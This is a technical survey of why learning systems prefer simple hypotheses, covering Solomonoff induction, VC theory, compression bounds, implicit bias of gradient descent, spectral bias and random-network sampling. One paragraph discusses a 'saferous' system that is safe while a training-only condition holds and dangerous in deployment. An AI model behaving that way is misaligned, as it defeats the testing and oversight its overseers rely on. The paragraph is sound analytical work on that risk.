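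Ebtekar and colleagues cite a stronger result, proved by Leike and Hutter, that a suitable choice of universal language can give Solomonoff's mixture any distribution over sequences of a given finite length. They also point out that any set of probabilities can be redescribed as a preference for simplicity by giving the most likely sequences the shortest codes, so calling a sequence simple can just mean that it was already considered likely.

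### Accessibility from a vantage point

Marcus Hutter, who argued for Solomonoff induction in 2011, also co-wrote this criticism with two others. Ebtekar and colleagues respond to it by giving up absolute simplicity. They instead measure how accessible a method is to a particular learner by the length of the shortest instruction that would retrieve it. Someone can specify the text of *Hamlet* by writing out the play, supplying a compressed file, giving a download command or, if the listener knows the play by heart, saying "Text of Hamlet". The length depends on what the listener already has, which they call the information vantage point.

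Formally, the vantage point is a universal computer U with access to a store of information q, such as a snapshot of the internet. M^q(x) is the probability that a random program with access to q prints something beginning with x. If q contains English dictionaries and colour science but includes grue only as a philosophical example, "green" is more accessible than "grue". This resembles Goodman's own answer, that "green" is better entrenched. More information isn't always useful, though. A library of every possible 410-page book adds nothing, because the directions to a particular book are as complex as its text.

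Their Theorem 3 compares M^q with any rival predictor μ_p, where p is the rival's code. It uses a quantity MI^q(p : x), the number of bits by which M^q's loss on the data x would fall if it could also read p. For all p, q and x, up to constants that depend only on U,

L(M^q, x) − L(μ_p, x) ≤ MI^q(p : x) − MI^p(q : x) ≤ MI^q(p : x).

In words, a rival can outpredict M^q only to the extent that its code contains information about the data that is missing from q. To prove this, we first note that a universal mixture that can read p can also run p, so M^p does at least as well as μ_p, up to a constant. We then compare M^q and M^p with a third mixture that reads both p and q. M^q trails this mixture by MI^q(p : x), and M^p trails it by MI^p(q : x), so M^q trails M^p by the first gap minus the second. The second gap is at least zero, up to a constant, which gives the final inequality.

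The theorem allows a program with next year's football results written into it to beat M^q at forecasting them. A program gains nothing from containing an endless list of random numbers, however long that makes its code. A further theorem shows that nobody can expect to create the missing information. If a program of r bits writes p using only q and random numbers, MI^q(p : x) averages at most r bits plus a constant. Ebtekar and colleagues assume that engineers are computable processes, so this limit covers anything an engineer could design from q and random numbers.

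Like Schurz's result, the theorem compares predictors. If the data are random, M^q and all its accessible rivals do badly, and Ebtekar and colleagues accept that nothing guarantees accurate predictions. An older kind of bound covers all rivals, including inaccessible ones, but it requires the data to come from a computable process and weakens as that process becomes more complex. Ebtekar and colleagues consider the older bound less useful because our vantage point limits the methods we can use but not how complex the world is.

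The theorem is also restricted to logarithmic loss, and its bound can fail for the many systems that have to commit to an answer and are either right or wrong. For such systems, Putnam's construction produces a sequence on which M^q gets every bit wrong, while either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time. These two programs are trivial and contain no information about the sequence, so the theorem's bound would be close to zero, but the true regret is at least half the length of the sequence. Ebtekar and colleagues answer that such a sequence is unnatural because constructing it requires the incomputable M^q, and they leave a bound for other kinds of loss to future work.

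The theorem also does not determine how confident we should be that a pattern will continue. Suppose a learner has seen n zeros in a row. If it treats them as the start of the sequence it is predicting, its probability that the next bit is 1 approaches zero as n grows. If it stores the zeros in q and starts a new sequence, that probability never falls below a fixed positive value, however large n is. The bound applies in both cases, because in the second the mixture is compared with programs that are scored only on the new sequence.

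Ebtekar and colleagues adapt grue to AI safety by defining "saferous" as "safe while E, dangerous otherwise", where E is any condition that holds throughout training but not in deployment. Training a system on safe responses therefore also trains it on saferous ones. In principle, we could use M^q to find out whether a mistake comes from a poor algorithm or from uninformative data. If an image classifier recognises water birds by the water behind them, for instance, we could check whether M^q would do the same. But nobody can compute M^q, so we can't make this comparison in practice.

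### What classical theory proves about simplicity

*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) examines a different use of simplicity, to explain why neural networks work on new data. It contrasts such explanations with classical statistical learning theory, in which a kind of Occam's razor is a theorem.

Classical theory starts with a class of candidate classifiers. For example, suppose a shopper predicts whether a mango is good from its colour and softness. Each mango is then a point in a square, and a classifier might be a straight line that separates good from bad. The capacity of the class, known as its Vapnik–Chervonenkis or VC dimension, is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines can produce all eight labellings of three points that don't lie in a row, but no four points allow all 16, so their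 capacity is 3.

The central theorem, which applies to two labels and i.i.d. data, links a class's capacity to the generalisation gap, the difference between a classifier's training error and its true error rate. A class has finite capacity if and only if, for every margin ε and failure probability δ, there is a sample size at which, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class has a gap of at most ε. Classes with lower capacity need fewer examples to reach this guarantee.

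This result does not assume that the world is simple. A low-capacity class may contain no good classifier, but then the training error will probably be high and the user will notice. The individual functions in the class do not have to be simple either. A finite class gets its guarantee from its size alone, and on the 19 points of the counting example, there are exactly as many functions of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀ as there are straight lines. Conversely, the curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable parameter but infinite capacity.

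### Networks that fit random labels

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues in 2017 showed that classical theory doesn't explain the success of neural networks. They replaced the labels in a standard set of pictures with random ones and trained ordinary image networks on the result. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, even though no pattern linked them to the pictures. With the correct labels, the same networks fitted the training data and did well on new pictures.

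The networks fit the random labels, which they should have failed to do if training could reach only a small, low-capacity part of what a network can represent. Zhang and colleagues also switched off the standard methods for keeping networks simple, such as penalties on large weights. Accuracy on new pictures dropped slightly but remained good.

Sterkenburg and colleagues also consider data with errors in the labels. If even the best possible classifier is wrong 10% of the time, a network with no training errors must have a true error rate of at least 10%. Its generalisation gap is therefore at least 10 percentage points, whatever the size of the training set, so no theorem can guarantee a smaller one.

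The classical theorems remain true, but their conditions aren't met here. Researchers have therefore looked for an explanation in which of the many networks that fit the data perfectly training tends to produce. Mikhail Belkin proposes that training selects the smoothest function. Andrew Gordon Wilson proposes that it favours functions with low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning those that a short program can compute. Both describe the preference they propose as Occam's razor or something close to it.

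Sterkenburg and colleagues object that these accounts have changed what "simple" applies to. Classical theory proves a link between the capacity of a hypothesis class and the generalisation gap. The newer accounts rely on the simplicity of a single function, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for that. They argue that calling this "simplicity" hides a substantive assumption about which functions are likely to be right. The assumption may be true, but it needs its own defence, including a defence of the language used to measure simplicity.

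### A bound based on compression

There is a bound that seems to supply the missing theorem. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, use it for a classifier h whose shortest description takes K(h) bits. For n i.i.d. examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √((K(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

With 50,000 examples and 99% confidence, a classifier that compresses to 1,000 bits has a true error at most 8.4 percentage points above its training error. This bound also distinguishes the two cases that Zhang and colleagues compared. A network that reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten classes must contain the information in those labels, about 166,000 bits, so the bound allows a gap of more than 100 points and is useless. A network trained on real labels may compress much further.

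But the bound holds for any language chosen before seeing the data, including one in which strange functions are short. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that compression bounds in general are tight only if the functions that fit the data are compressible in the chosen language, which is an assumption about the learning problem. Like the earlier i.i.d. guarantees, this bound barely separates f from g. If f takes 1,000 bits and g takes 1,040, their margins are about 8.4 and 8.5 points.

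### How far real data compress

Goldblum and colleagues try to support the assumption with evidence. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so hardly any long strings have a short description. The probability that a uniformly random string can be shortened by k bits or more is at most 2^(1−k), which is less than one in 500 for k = 10. If real data compress substantially, they are very different from the uniformly random data on which all learners perform equally well on average.

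A collection of Amazon reviews compressed to 393 MB and a collection of recorded speech to 8.36 GB, including the size of the decompression program. After the data were shuffled, the same method compressed them only to 837 MB and 9.69 GB. A uniformly random text dataset would have a chance of less than 1 in 10^1,292,913,987 of compressing as well as the reviews did. Trained networks also compressed the labels of picture collections and of most of the tables tested.

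In another test, they rearranged tables of data, such as airline delays, into pictures and trained a convolutional network on them. The network's built-in assumption about neighbouring pixels was false here, but it still performed well, and the compression bound accounted for most of its performance. They made the networks compressible by training them with far fewer adjustable numbers than usual, so the bounds do not directly cover ordinary training. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite work by Damien Teney and others, who found that the usual simplicity bias suits pictures but is inadequate for some other tasks, including those that use tables.

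Language models also favour simple sequences. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They tested GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, and found that the probability it gave to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the sequence's shortest formula. This bias was stronger in the larger versions of GPT-3.

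GPT-3 had already been trained on a great deal of human text, so its smaller predecessor GPT-2 was also tested before any training, with random weights. Each model generated 100,000 sequences of 100 binary symbols, and the complexity of a sequence was measured as the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated.

| Source of the sequences | Mean complexity |
|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 98.36 |
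| GPT-2 Base, untrained | 98.00 |
| GPT-2 Medium, untrained | 97.99 |
| GPT-2 Large, untrained | 98.00 |
| GPT-2 Base, trained | 60.81 |
| GPT-2 Medium, trained | 48.41 |
| GPT-2 Large, trained | 46.34 |

The untrained models favour simpler sequences, and with so many samples the difference is far too large to be chance. But the difference is only about 0.4 points on a 100-point scale, while training lowers the average by 37 to 52 points. The untrained preference was easier to see on sequences of ten symbols, where probability fell exponentially as complexity rose. This measure detects only repetition, and later experiments on random networks use broader ones. Still, most of the preference in the table came from training on past text.

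### From past data to future data

These results show that the uniform average is a bad description of the data people have collected. They do not show that future data will be simple, and inferring this from past compressibility would be circular. All the emeralds examined before t can be summarised in one word, "green" or "grue", and both words compress the record equally well. Ebtekar and colleagues raise this objection. They agree that real data and neural networks share a structure, but ask in which language that structure is simple. They note that the counting result for series of problems is also an objection to any argument from past success.

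Even assuming that the whole sequence, past and future, is highly compressible would not make the next prediction safe. A million zeros followed by a thousand random bits can be described in little more than a thousand bits, a saving of over 99.8%. But nobody could predict the last thousand bits, or tell from the zeros when they would begin. We would need the stronger assumption that any change in the pattern takes too many bits to describe, and that number again depends on the language.

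Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that no one can mathematically prove facts about the distribution of real datasets. Their evidence is useful to someone who already accepts induction, because it suggests that one general bias may work across many subjects. This doesn't answer Hume, but it is probably what most engineers want.

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three other ways to defend the bias toward simplicity. The first is to adopt it as a basic principle of inductive reasoning. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen does this with the principle that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature, and he accepts that it has no ultimate justification. The second, related way is to assume that the world itself is simple. They reply that the success of machine learning may be evidence for a simple world, but that the task was to explain this success. The third is to credit people,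 who collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns for a machine to find. This would explain success on curated datasets, but it gives less reason for confidence about uncurated inputs.

The most cautious approach defends a particular bias for a particular subject. Robert Batterman and James Woodward do this for photographs, which have characteristic statistical regularities that deep networks are well suited to exploit. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this something of a retreat from a general principle, but it is the version that a specialist could check before using a system. As with Norton's local facts, the specialist could do so only by further induction.

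Such a check requires knowing which bias the network has. Zhang and colleagues showed that, for linear models with at least as many parameters as examples, gradient descent converges to the perfectly fitting solution with the smallest weights. Having small weights is different from being describable by a short program, so an argument for preferring one does not automatically justify preferring the other.

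## Theorems on which solution gradient descent selects

The bias toward small weights comes from how gradient descent updates the weights, not from any term in the loss. We can derive it in a model with two weights and one training example.

### One equation with two unknowns

The model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its only training example is the input (1, 2) with the correct output 5, so the weights fit perfectly whenever w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this equation, including (5, 0), (1, 2) and (0, 2.5).

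Let r = w₁ + 2w₂ − 5 be the error and ½r² the loss. The gradient is (r, 2r), a multiple of the training input (1, 2), so every step moves the weights along the same line. If they start at (0, 0), they always have the form (c, 2c), and the only such pair that fits is (1, 2). This is also the solution with the smallest squared length, because every other solution is (1, 2) + s(2, −1) for some s and has squared length 5 + 5s². If the weights start at (3, 0) instead, training ends at (3.4, 0.8), the solution nearest to that starting point.

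With more examples, the gradient is a sum of multiples of the training inputs, so the same argument applies. This is the smallest-weights result that Zhang and colleagues gave for linear models. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) states its conditions as squared error and a start from zero. An input at right angles to every training input, such as (2, −1) here, therefore always gets the output 0, which is an assumption about unobserved cases that no engineer wrote down.

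The same arithmetic gives a small version of the grue problem. Suppose the first input is always 1, the second depends on whether the date is before or after t, and every output in training is 2.

- If the second input is 0 before t and 1 afterwards, training from zero gives the weights (2, 0), and the prediction after t is still 2.
- If it is 1 before t and 0 afterwards, training gives (1, 1), and the prediction drops to 1 at t.

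Both codings contain the same information, and both models fit the past perfectly. The choice of coding matters here as the choice between a green–blue and a grue–bleen language mattered for program length.

### The same model with different parameters

In *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) rewrote each weight wᵢ as uᵢ² − vᵢ². The model can still represent every pair (w₁, w₂), but gradient descent now adjusts the u's and v's. We start them all at the same value α, so w₁ = w₂ = 0, and take very small steps.

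The slope of the loss with respect to uᵢ is proportional to uᵢ itself, so uᵢ grows exponentially and vᵢ shrinks exponentially. At any moment uᵢ = αe^(xᵢs) and vᵢ = αe^(−xᵢs), where s is a number that rises from zero until the example fits. Therefore

wᵢ = α²(e^(2xᵢs) − e^(−2xᵢs)).

The exponent for w₂ is twice the exponent for w₁, because x₂ = 2 and x₁ = 1. If α is tiny, both weights have a long way to grow, and w₂ fits the example almost alone before w₁ has become noticeable. Solving w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 for four values of α gives:

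| Starting value α | w₁ | w₂ | Prediction at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 2.04 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 2.42 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 2.49 | 0.02 |

As α approaches zero, the weights approach (0, 2.5). Of all the solutions, this one has the smallest sum of absolute values, 2.5 compared with 3 for (1, 2). The original and rewritten models have the same training data, loss and set of available rules, but at the new input (1, 0) the original predicts 1 and the rewritten one predicts nearly 0.

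Woodworth and colleagues prove that for every α, training selects the perfect fit with the smallest value of Σ q(wᵢ/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2). For small z, q(z) is close to z²/4, so as α grows, the selected fit approaches the one with the smallest squared length. For large z, q(z) grows like |z| log|z|, so as α shrinks, the selected fit approaches the one with the smallest sum of absolute values.

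A small absolute sum tends to mean that most weights are zero, which is a good bias if only a few inputs matter. If 10 of 10,000 inputs matter, the number of examples needed is proportional to 10 × ln 10,000, or about 92, for the smallest absolute sum, but to 10,000 for the smallest squared length. But α generally has to be exponentially small to get close to the solution with the smallest absolute sum, and Woodworth and colleagues suspect that experiments at such scales may be infeasible. Real training would then end somewhere between the two extremes. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) adds that, in a similar model, very unequal starting weights in the two layers push the result back toward the large-α solution.

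### The widest margin

In classification, the usual loss has no lowest point for gradient descent to reach. Suppose a straight line through the origin separates the training points labelled +1 from those labelled −1. The logistic loss keeps falling as the scores of the correct labels rise, so the weights grow without limit. Only their direction affects the predicted labels, and Soudry and colleagues proved which direction they approach. After t steps,

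w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 for its correct label, and ρ(t) grows so slowly that it stops affecting the direction. The line defined by ŵ has the widest possible margin, meaning that its distance from the nearest training point is as large as possible.

This happens because an example with score m contributes about e^(−m) to the gradient, so an example with a score of 20 contributes about 22,000 times less than one with a score of 10. Once the weights are large, almost the entire gradient comes from the points nearest the line, and the weights become a combination of those points. Unlike the result for squared error, this one holds from any starting point, provided the steps are small enough. But convergence is very slow. The margin's shortfall after t steps is proportional to 1/log t, so going from a thousand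 steps to a million only halves it, while the loss falls about a thousandfold. A classifier can therefore keep changing its answers on new inputs long after it has labelled every training example correctly.

The widest-margin classifier depends on the units of measurement. Suppose the training examples are (1, 2), labelled +1, and (−1, −2), labelled −1. Either feature alone would separate them. The widest-margin weights are proportional to (1, 2), so a new input (1, −1), on which the features disagree, scores 1 − 2 = −1 and gets the label −1. Recording the second feature in units four times as large changes the training points to (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5), and the new input to (1, −0.25). The weights are then proportional to (1, 0.5), so the new input scores 1 − 0.125 = 0.875 and gets the label +1.

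The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) uses the theorem to explain why such classifiers do well on new data, because statistical bounds on their error are lower when the margin is wide. But these bounds assume i.i.d. examples, so if the source never produces an input on which the two features disagree, the bounds don't cover such an input.

Researchers have extended the result beyond single-layer models. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) reports the same bias for deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinear functions between them. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to do machine-learning research, describes an analogous theorem by Lyu and Li for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. Lyu and Li also trained networks on standard sets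 of small images and saw margins keep growing after the networks fit the training data perfectly. However, Soudry and colleagues point out that Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, has a different bias.

### Which patterns a network learns first

Gradient descent also fits some patterns in the training data much sooner than others. The theory is clearest for extremely wide networks, whose weights barely move from their random starting values during training. The output is then approximately a linear function of the weights, though still a nonlinear function of the input.

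For such a network, we can calculate how much a training step that corrects the output on one training example changes the output on another. These numbers form a table K, the neural tangent kernel, which stays constant during training in the infinitely wide limit. With very small steps, the errors e on the training examples follow de/dt = −ηKe, where η is the learning rate. An eigenvector of K is a pattern of errors across the examples that shrinks without changing shape, and its eigenvalue λ determines how fast it shrinks. After time t, a fraction exp(−ηλt) of the pattern remains.

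Suppose two nearly identical inputs each affect their own output with strength 0.505 and the other's with strength 0.495. If both outputs are too low by the same amount, the corrections add up, and λ = 0.505 + 0.495 = 1. If one is too low and the other equally too high, the corrections nearly cancel, and λ = 0.505 − 0.495 = 0.01. At ηt = 5, only 0.7% of the shared error remains, compared with 95% of the opposed error. If the correct outputs are 1 and 0 and the network starts at 0 for both, its outputs are then about 0.52 and 0.47. It has learned the average of the correct outputs but almost nothing about their difference, which would take 100 times as long to learn equally well.

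Functions that change slowly from one input to the next mostly need shared corrections, while functions that oscillate rapidly need opposed ones. As a result, networks tend to learn slowly varying (low-frequency) components first, which is known as spectral bias. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of this for wide two-layer networks of finite size that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. When inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, these networks learn low-degree polynomials faster than high-degree ones, and with fewer examples and units. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) notes that the difference in speed grows polynomially with frequency for networks that use ReLU and exponentially for those that use smooth functions, so the smooth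 networks may be unable to learn high frequencies in practice.

Training time therefore acts as part of the inductive bias. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026) analyses image-generating networks in the same wide limit and finds that stopping training at a given time is equivalent to ignoring all patterns with eigenvalues below a cutoff that falls as training continues.

However, networks do not always learn low frequencies first. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) argues that the bias is toward the principal modes of the dataset, roughly the directions in which the inputs vary most. In its toy example, changing the input features makes the network learn frequencies near a chosen value before low ones. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) connects the largest eigenvalues with shortcuts, which are rules that work on the training data by using a feature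 irrelevant to the intended task. If the background varies more than the animal in a set of pictures, a network could learn the background first.

### Beyond the range of the training data

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that a wide two-layer ReLU network trained by gradient descent approaches a straight line along every direction away from the origin. The slope is within ε of its final value once the distance from the origin is of order 1/ε. The theorem doesn't determine that slope. Suppose a network fits y = x² very closely between −2 and 2, then continues with the curve's slope at x = 2, which is 4. Beyond that point it follows the line y = 4x − 4, so it predicts 8 instead of 9 at x = 3, and 36 instead of 100 at x = 10.

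In experiments with various depths, widths and step sizes, Xu and colleagues fitted straight lines to the networks' predictions outside the training range. R², a measure of fit with a maximum of 1, always exceeded 0.99. Networks trained on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions extrapolated badly.

Part of this follows from the architecture alone. Each ReLU unit computes a function with one kink, and a network of these units is exactly straight beyond its last kink. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda, 2020) proves this for ReLU networks of any fixed depth. It also proves that networks built from tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1, approach a constant as the input grows. Neither kind of network can continue a sine wave indefinitely, whatever its weights. Xu and colleagues add that training makes the straight part begin close to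 the data.

Ziyin and colleagues propose a different unit, x + sin²(x), which they call Snake. A Snake network trained on part of a sine wave continued it with the right frequency and a slightly wrong amplitude. They also prove that a wide enough Snake network can approximate any well-behaved periodic function everywhere. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. The engineer also has to suspect beforehand that the data might be periodic.

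According to a second theorem by Xu and colleagues, the same kind of ReLU network learns a linear rule correctly everywhere if there are enough examples and the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. In their experiments, errors were much larger when one input feature was constant in the training data or some features were only positive or only negative. They compare such data to pictures in which camels appear only in deserts, so some combinations of features are missing.

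Engineers can also build the nonlinear part of a rule into the network. To find the shortest route through a road map, an algorithm repeatedly adds a road's length to a known distance and keeps the smallest total. If the architecture takes the minimum, the trained part only has to learn addition, which is linear. Xu and colleagues found that networks with suitable built-in operations and training data could handle larger maps than those in training. But choosing which operation to build in requires already knowing much of the rule.

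### Longer inputs and new combinations

A text sequence can differ from the training data by being longer or more deeply nested than any sequence in it. Chang and Bisk (2025), in *Learning Model Successors*, argue that length is often the wrong measure of difficulty. Difficulty in counting depends on whether the number of objects exceeds the largest number seen in training, while difficulty in checking whether brackets balance depends on the depth of nesting. They report that common networks fail on larger counts and greater depths, and that transformers, the architecture behind current language models, need special techniques even to fit the training examples of the bracket task.

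A recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and keeps a fixed amount of memory, must fail to recognize balanced brackets once they are nested deeply enough. A memory of b bits has 2^b possible states, so if the network reads more than 2^b opening brackets, two different counts must leave it in the same state. It then gives the same output for any closing brackets that follow, although they can balance only one of the two counts. But 32 bits allow over four billion states, so failures at modest depths come from what the network learned, not from this limit on its memory.

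Chang and Bisk claim that more data, larger models and more computation at the time of use will not remove the problem, because models are currently trained to find patterns in data, not the step that leads from one level of difficulty to the next. The proofs about memory limits are too weak to establish this. A transformer that writes out intermediate steps can in principle carry out any computation, even with low-precision weights, so limits on what it can represent do not rule out counting. The proofs also do not show whether training leads it to a method that works at every length.

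Predicting the effect of new combinations of familiar inputs is another form of extrapolation. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (Šola, Shen and Bühlmann, 2026) proves that the effect of several drugs together can be predicted from data on each drug alone under two conditions. Random variation must enter the weighted sum of the doses before a nonlinear function is applied, and the outcome must always rise or always fall with that variation. The spread of responses to a single drug then reveals the shape of the function beyond the tested doses. The networks that implement the method do not explicitly enforce all of these assumptions, so the proof does not automatically cover a trained network.

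### Small weights and short programs

All these biases are about geometry or smoothness, not directly about program length. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a connection between program length and the size of a network's weights. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function, and N the smallest sum of squared weights of any network that computes it, measured in units of the smallest permitted squared weight. As K grows, the ratio of N to K/log₂K approaches 1.

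The proof depends on storing weights with a fixed precision. Every non-zero weight then adds at least one unit to N, so a small N means few non-zero weights. We can describe a network by listing the positions of these weights, using about log₂N bits for each, which gives a program of about N log₂N bits. Conversely, we can encode a program in the choice of which weights are non-zero, at about log₂K bits per weight. For a program of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 non-zero weights of the smallest size, though it becomes accurate only in the limit.

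The theorem also requires a network that can run any program by applying the same transformer block repeatedly, with memory that can grow without limit. Ordinary networks with a fixed number of layers don't meet this condition. The approximation is also too coarse to settle a grue problem, because forty extra bits for a condition about dates would add only a few units to N, far less than the error terms in the proof. Finally, the result depends on a choice of language, in the way Ebtekar and colleagues describe.

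Practical optimisers do not find this minimum. Musat's theorem is about the best possible network, and he leaves the course of training to future work. But engineers commonly use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and Musat lists other influences that favour small weights, including early stopping and noise in the data. He also cites training biases that are not forms of norm minimisation. No algorithm could find the minimum for every string of data, because it would then give a computable estimate of Kolmogorov complexity that is closer than computability theory allows.

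Choosing small weights at random doesn't produce the preference for short programs either. Musat considers ever larger networks whose weights are drawn independently from one distribution. Depending on that distribution, either almost none of the networks have small total weight, or almost all of them never output anything. He describes this as a partial result.

### From the theorems to realistic networks

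The theorem by Ziyin and colleagues assumes the least about training, because it holds for any weights and therefore for any optimiser and any data. It requires only that the network be a plain stack of ReLU or tanh layers. Someone who uses such a network to forecast prices can know before deployment that its forecasts will continue in straight lines or level off far outside the training range. The theorem is less useful for pictures. Pixel brightness has a fixed range, so a new picture can combine its pixels in a new way while every pixel stays within the range seen in training.

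The results that use the neural tangent kernel have more restrictive conditions. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) identifies the absence of feature learning as a key limitation of this regime. The weights stay so close to their random initial values that the network's features are effectively fixed, whereas pretraining is largely meant to create useful features. Woodworth and colleagues likewise think that small initial weights, which let the features change, are more relevant to the success of deep learning. *Spectral methods* (2026), an overview, accordingly says that the kernel explains spectral bias only in certain situations, although experiments have found the bias more widely.

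The simplest theorems apply exactly to one common use of large networks, in which engineers keep a pretrained network fixed and train only a final linear layer on its outputs. With plain gradient descent from zero and squared error, the layer's weights converge to the perfect fit with the smallest squared length, if a perfect fit exists. With logistic loss on separable data, the layer approaches the widest margin. Engineers can then state the layer's assumption in full, but only in terms of the features the pretrained network computes. To know what the assumption implies for a new kind of picture, they still have to find out what those features respond to.

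## Experiments that sample random networks

Gradient descent starts from random weights, and networks with random weights compute some functions more often than others. Researchers measure this bias by drawing all of a network's weights at random, recording which function the network computes, and repeating this millions of times. They then compare how often each function appears with how complex it is. No training takes place, so any bias they find comes from the architecture and the distribution the weights are drawn from.

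For a single unit, we can calculate exactly how often random weights produce each function. Suppose the unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive and 0 otherwise. There are 16 ways to assign outputs to the four possible input pairs. If we draw w₁, w₂ and b independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, the two constant functions ("always 0" and "always 1") together come up in 55% of draws, although they are only two of the 16. "Output 1 only if both inputs are 1" comes up in 1.5% of draws. "Output 1 if exactly one input is 1" never comes up, because no choice of weights produces it.

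### Which functions random weights produce

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, sampled random networks with seven yes-or-no inputs, two layers of 40 ReLU units and one yes-or-no output. Seven inputs allow 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 × 10³⁸, and this architecture can compute almost all of them.

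They drew up to ten billion sets of weights. Some functions came up again and again, though there would almost certainly have been no repeats if every function were equally likely. The r-th most common function had a probability close to 1/(88.7r), so the most common one made up about 1% of draws. If the same formula holds down to the rarest function, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. This is an extrapolation, because ten billion draws can directly show a range of only about ten orders.

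To measure complexity, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function as a string of 128 bits, one for each combination of inputs in a fixed order. They then applied a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which counts the new patterns in a string read from left to right. A string of zeros has very few new patterns, while a record of coin tosses has many. Every high-probability function had low complexity. But the measure depends on the order of the inputs, so shuffling that order would make some simple strings look random without changing any network. They therefore tried other measures, such as the size of the smallest logical expression for the function. These also correlated with probability, though they differed in which regularities they could detect.

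The researchers had expected this pattern from a result in algorithmic information theory. If a simple procedure turns random inputs into outputs, the probability of an output f is at most 2^(−aK(f)+b), where K(f) approximates the complexity of f, and a and b do not depend on f. With a = 1, each extra bit of complexity halves this limit, much as each extra bit halves a program's weight in Solomonoff induction. But the result doesn't prove that a network has any preference. It sets only an upper limit, so a simple function can still be rare.

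A larger test used a four-layer convolutional network and 1,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. Complexity here was roughly the number of pictures close to a boundary between labels, and labellings with few such pictures were again more probable. The untrained language models slightly favoured repetitive sequences, which suggests that the preference for simplicity is not limited to networks that classify pictures, although its size depends heavily on the measure.

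### Weakening the preference

A correlation between simplicity and frequency doesn't show that the preference for simplicity makes trained networks work on new data. Testing that requires changing the preference, but in ReLU networks, changing the distribution of the weights barely affects it. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) instead used ten-layer tanh networks, with weights drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Raising σ from 1 to 8 pushes these networks into a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and makes complex functions more likely.

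They trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit each training set. When the correct function was simple, the networks with σ = 8 made many more errors than those with σ = 1. The difference shrank as the correct function became more complex, and both did badly on very complex functions.

The networks with σ = 8 still strongly preferred simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest ones were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But this preference was too weak to offset the greater number of complex functions, since the number with complexity K grows as 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel and random draws spread about evenly over all levels of complexity, which is roughly what happened at σ = 1. If the probability is proportional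 to 2^(−0.9K) instead, the total for each level grows as 2^(0.1K), so functions of complexity 100 together come up 1,024 times as often as those of complexity 0. A slightly weaker preference can therefore produce very different functions.

Changing σ also changes how gradient descent moves through the space of weights, which could also have caused the extra errors. To check this, Mingard and colleagues predicted the complexity of the trained networks' functions without using any information from training. They multiplied the probability that a random draw has a given complexity by the chance that the most accurate functions of that complexity fit the training examples. The predictions matched the main trends for both values of σ.

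On CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, larger σ also reduced accuracy on new pictures. The full calculation is not feasible for networks this large, so the explanation depends on their being similar to the small ones. Mingard and colleagues also think that much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimiser adds.

### Activation functions and matching the bias to the task

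Neural networks use nonlinear functions, such as ReLU and tanh, called activation functions. In 2024, Damien Teney and others reported from experiments on untrained networks that ReLU is critical to typical architectures' preference for simple functions. If so, changing the activation function should give a network a different inductive bias, which some tasks may need.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, searched for the best activation function for each of more than 20 datasets. They represented the function as straight segments joining about 50 points. In each round, they trained a network with the current function, then adjusted the heights of the points to improve the network's accuracy on examples held back from training. Every round started from new random weights and a new split of the data, so that the final function would also work in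 other networks.

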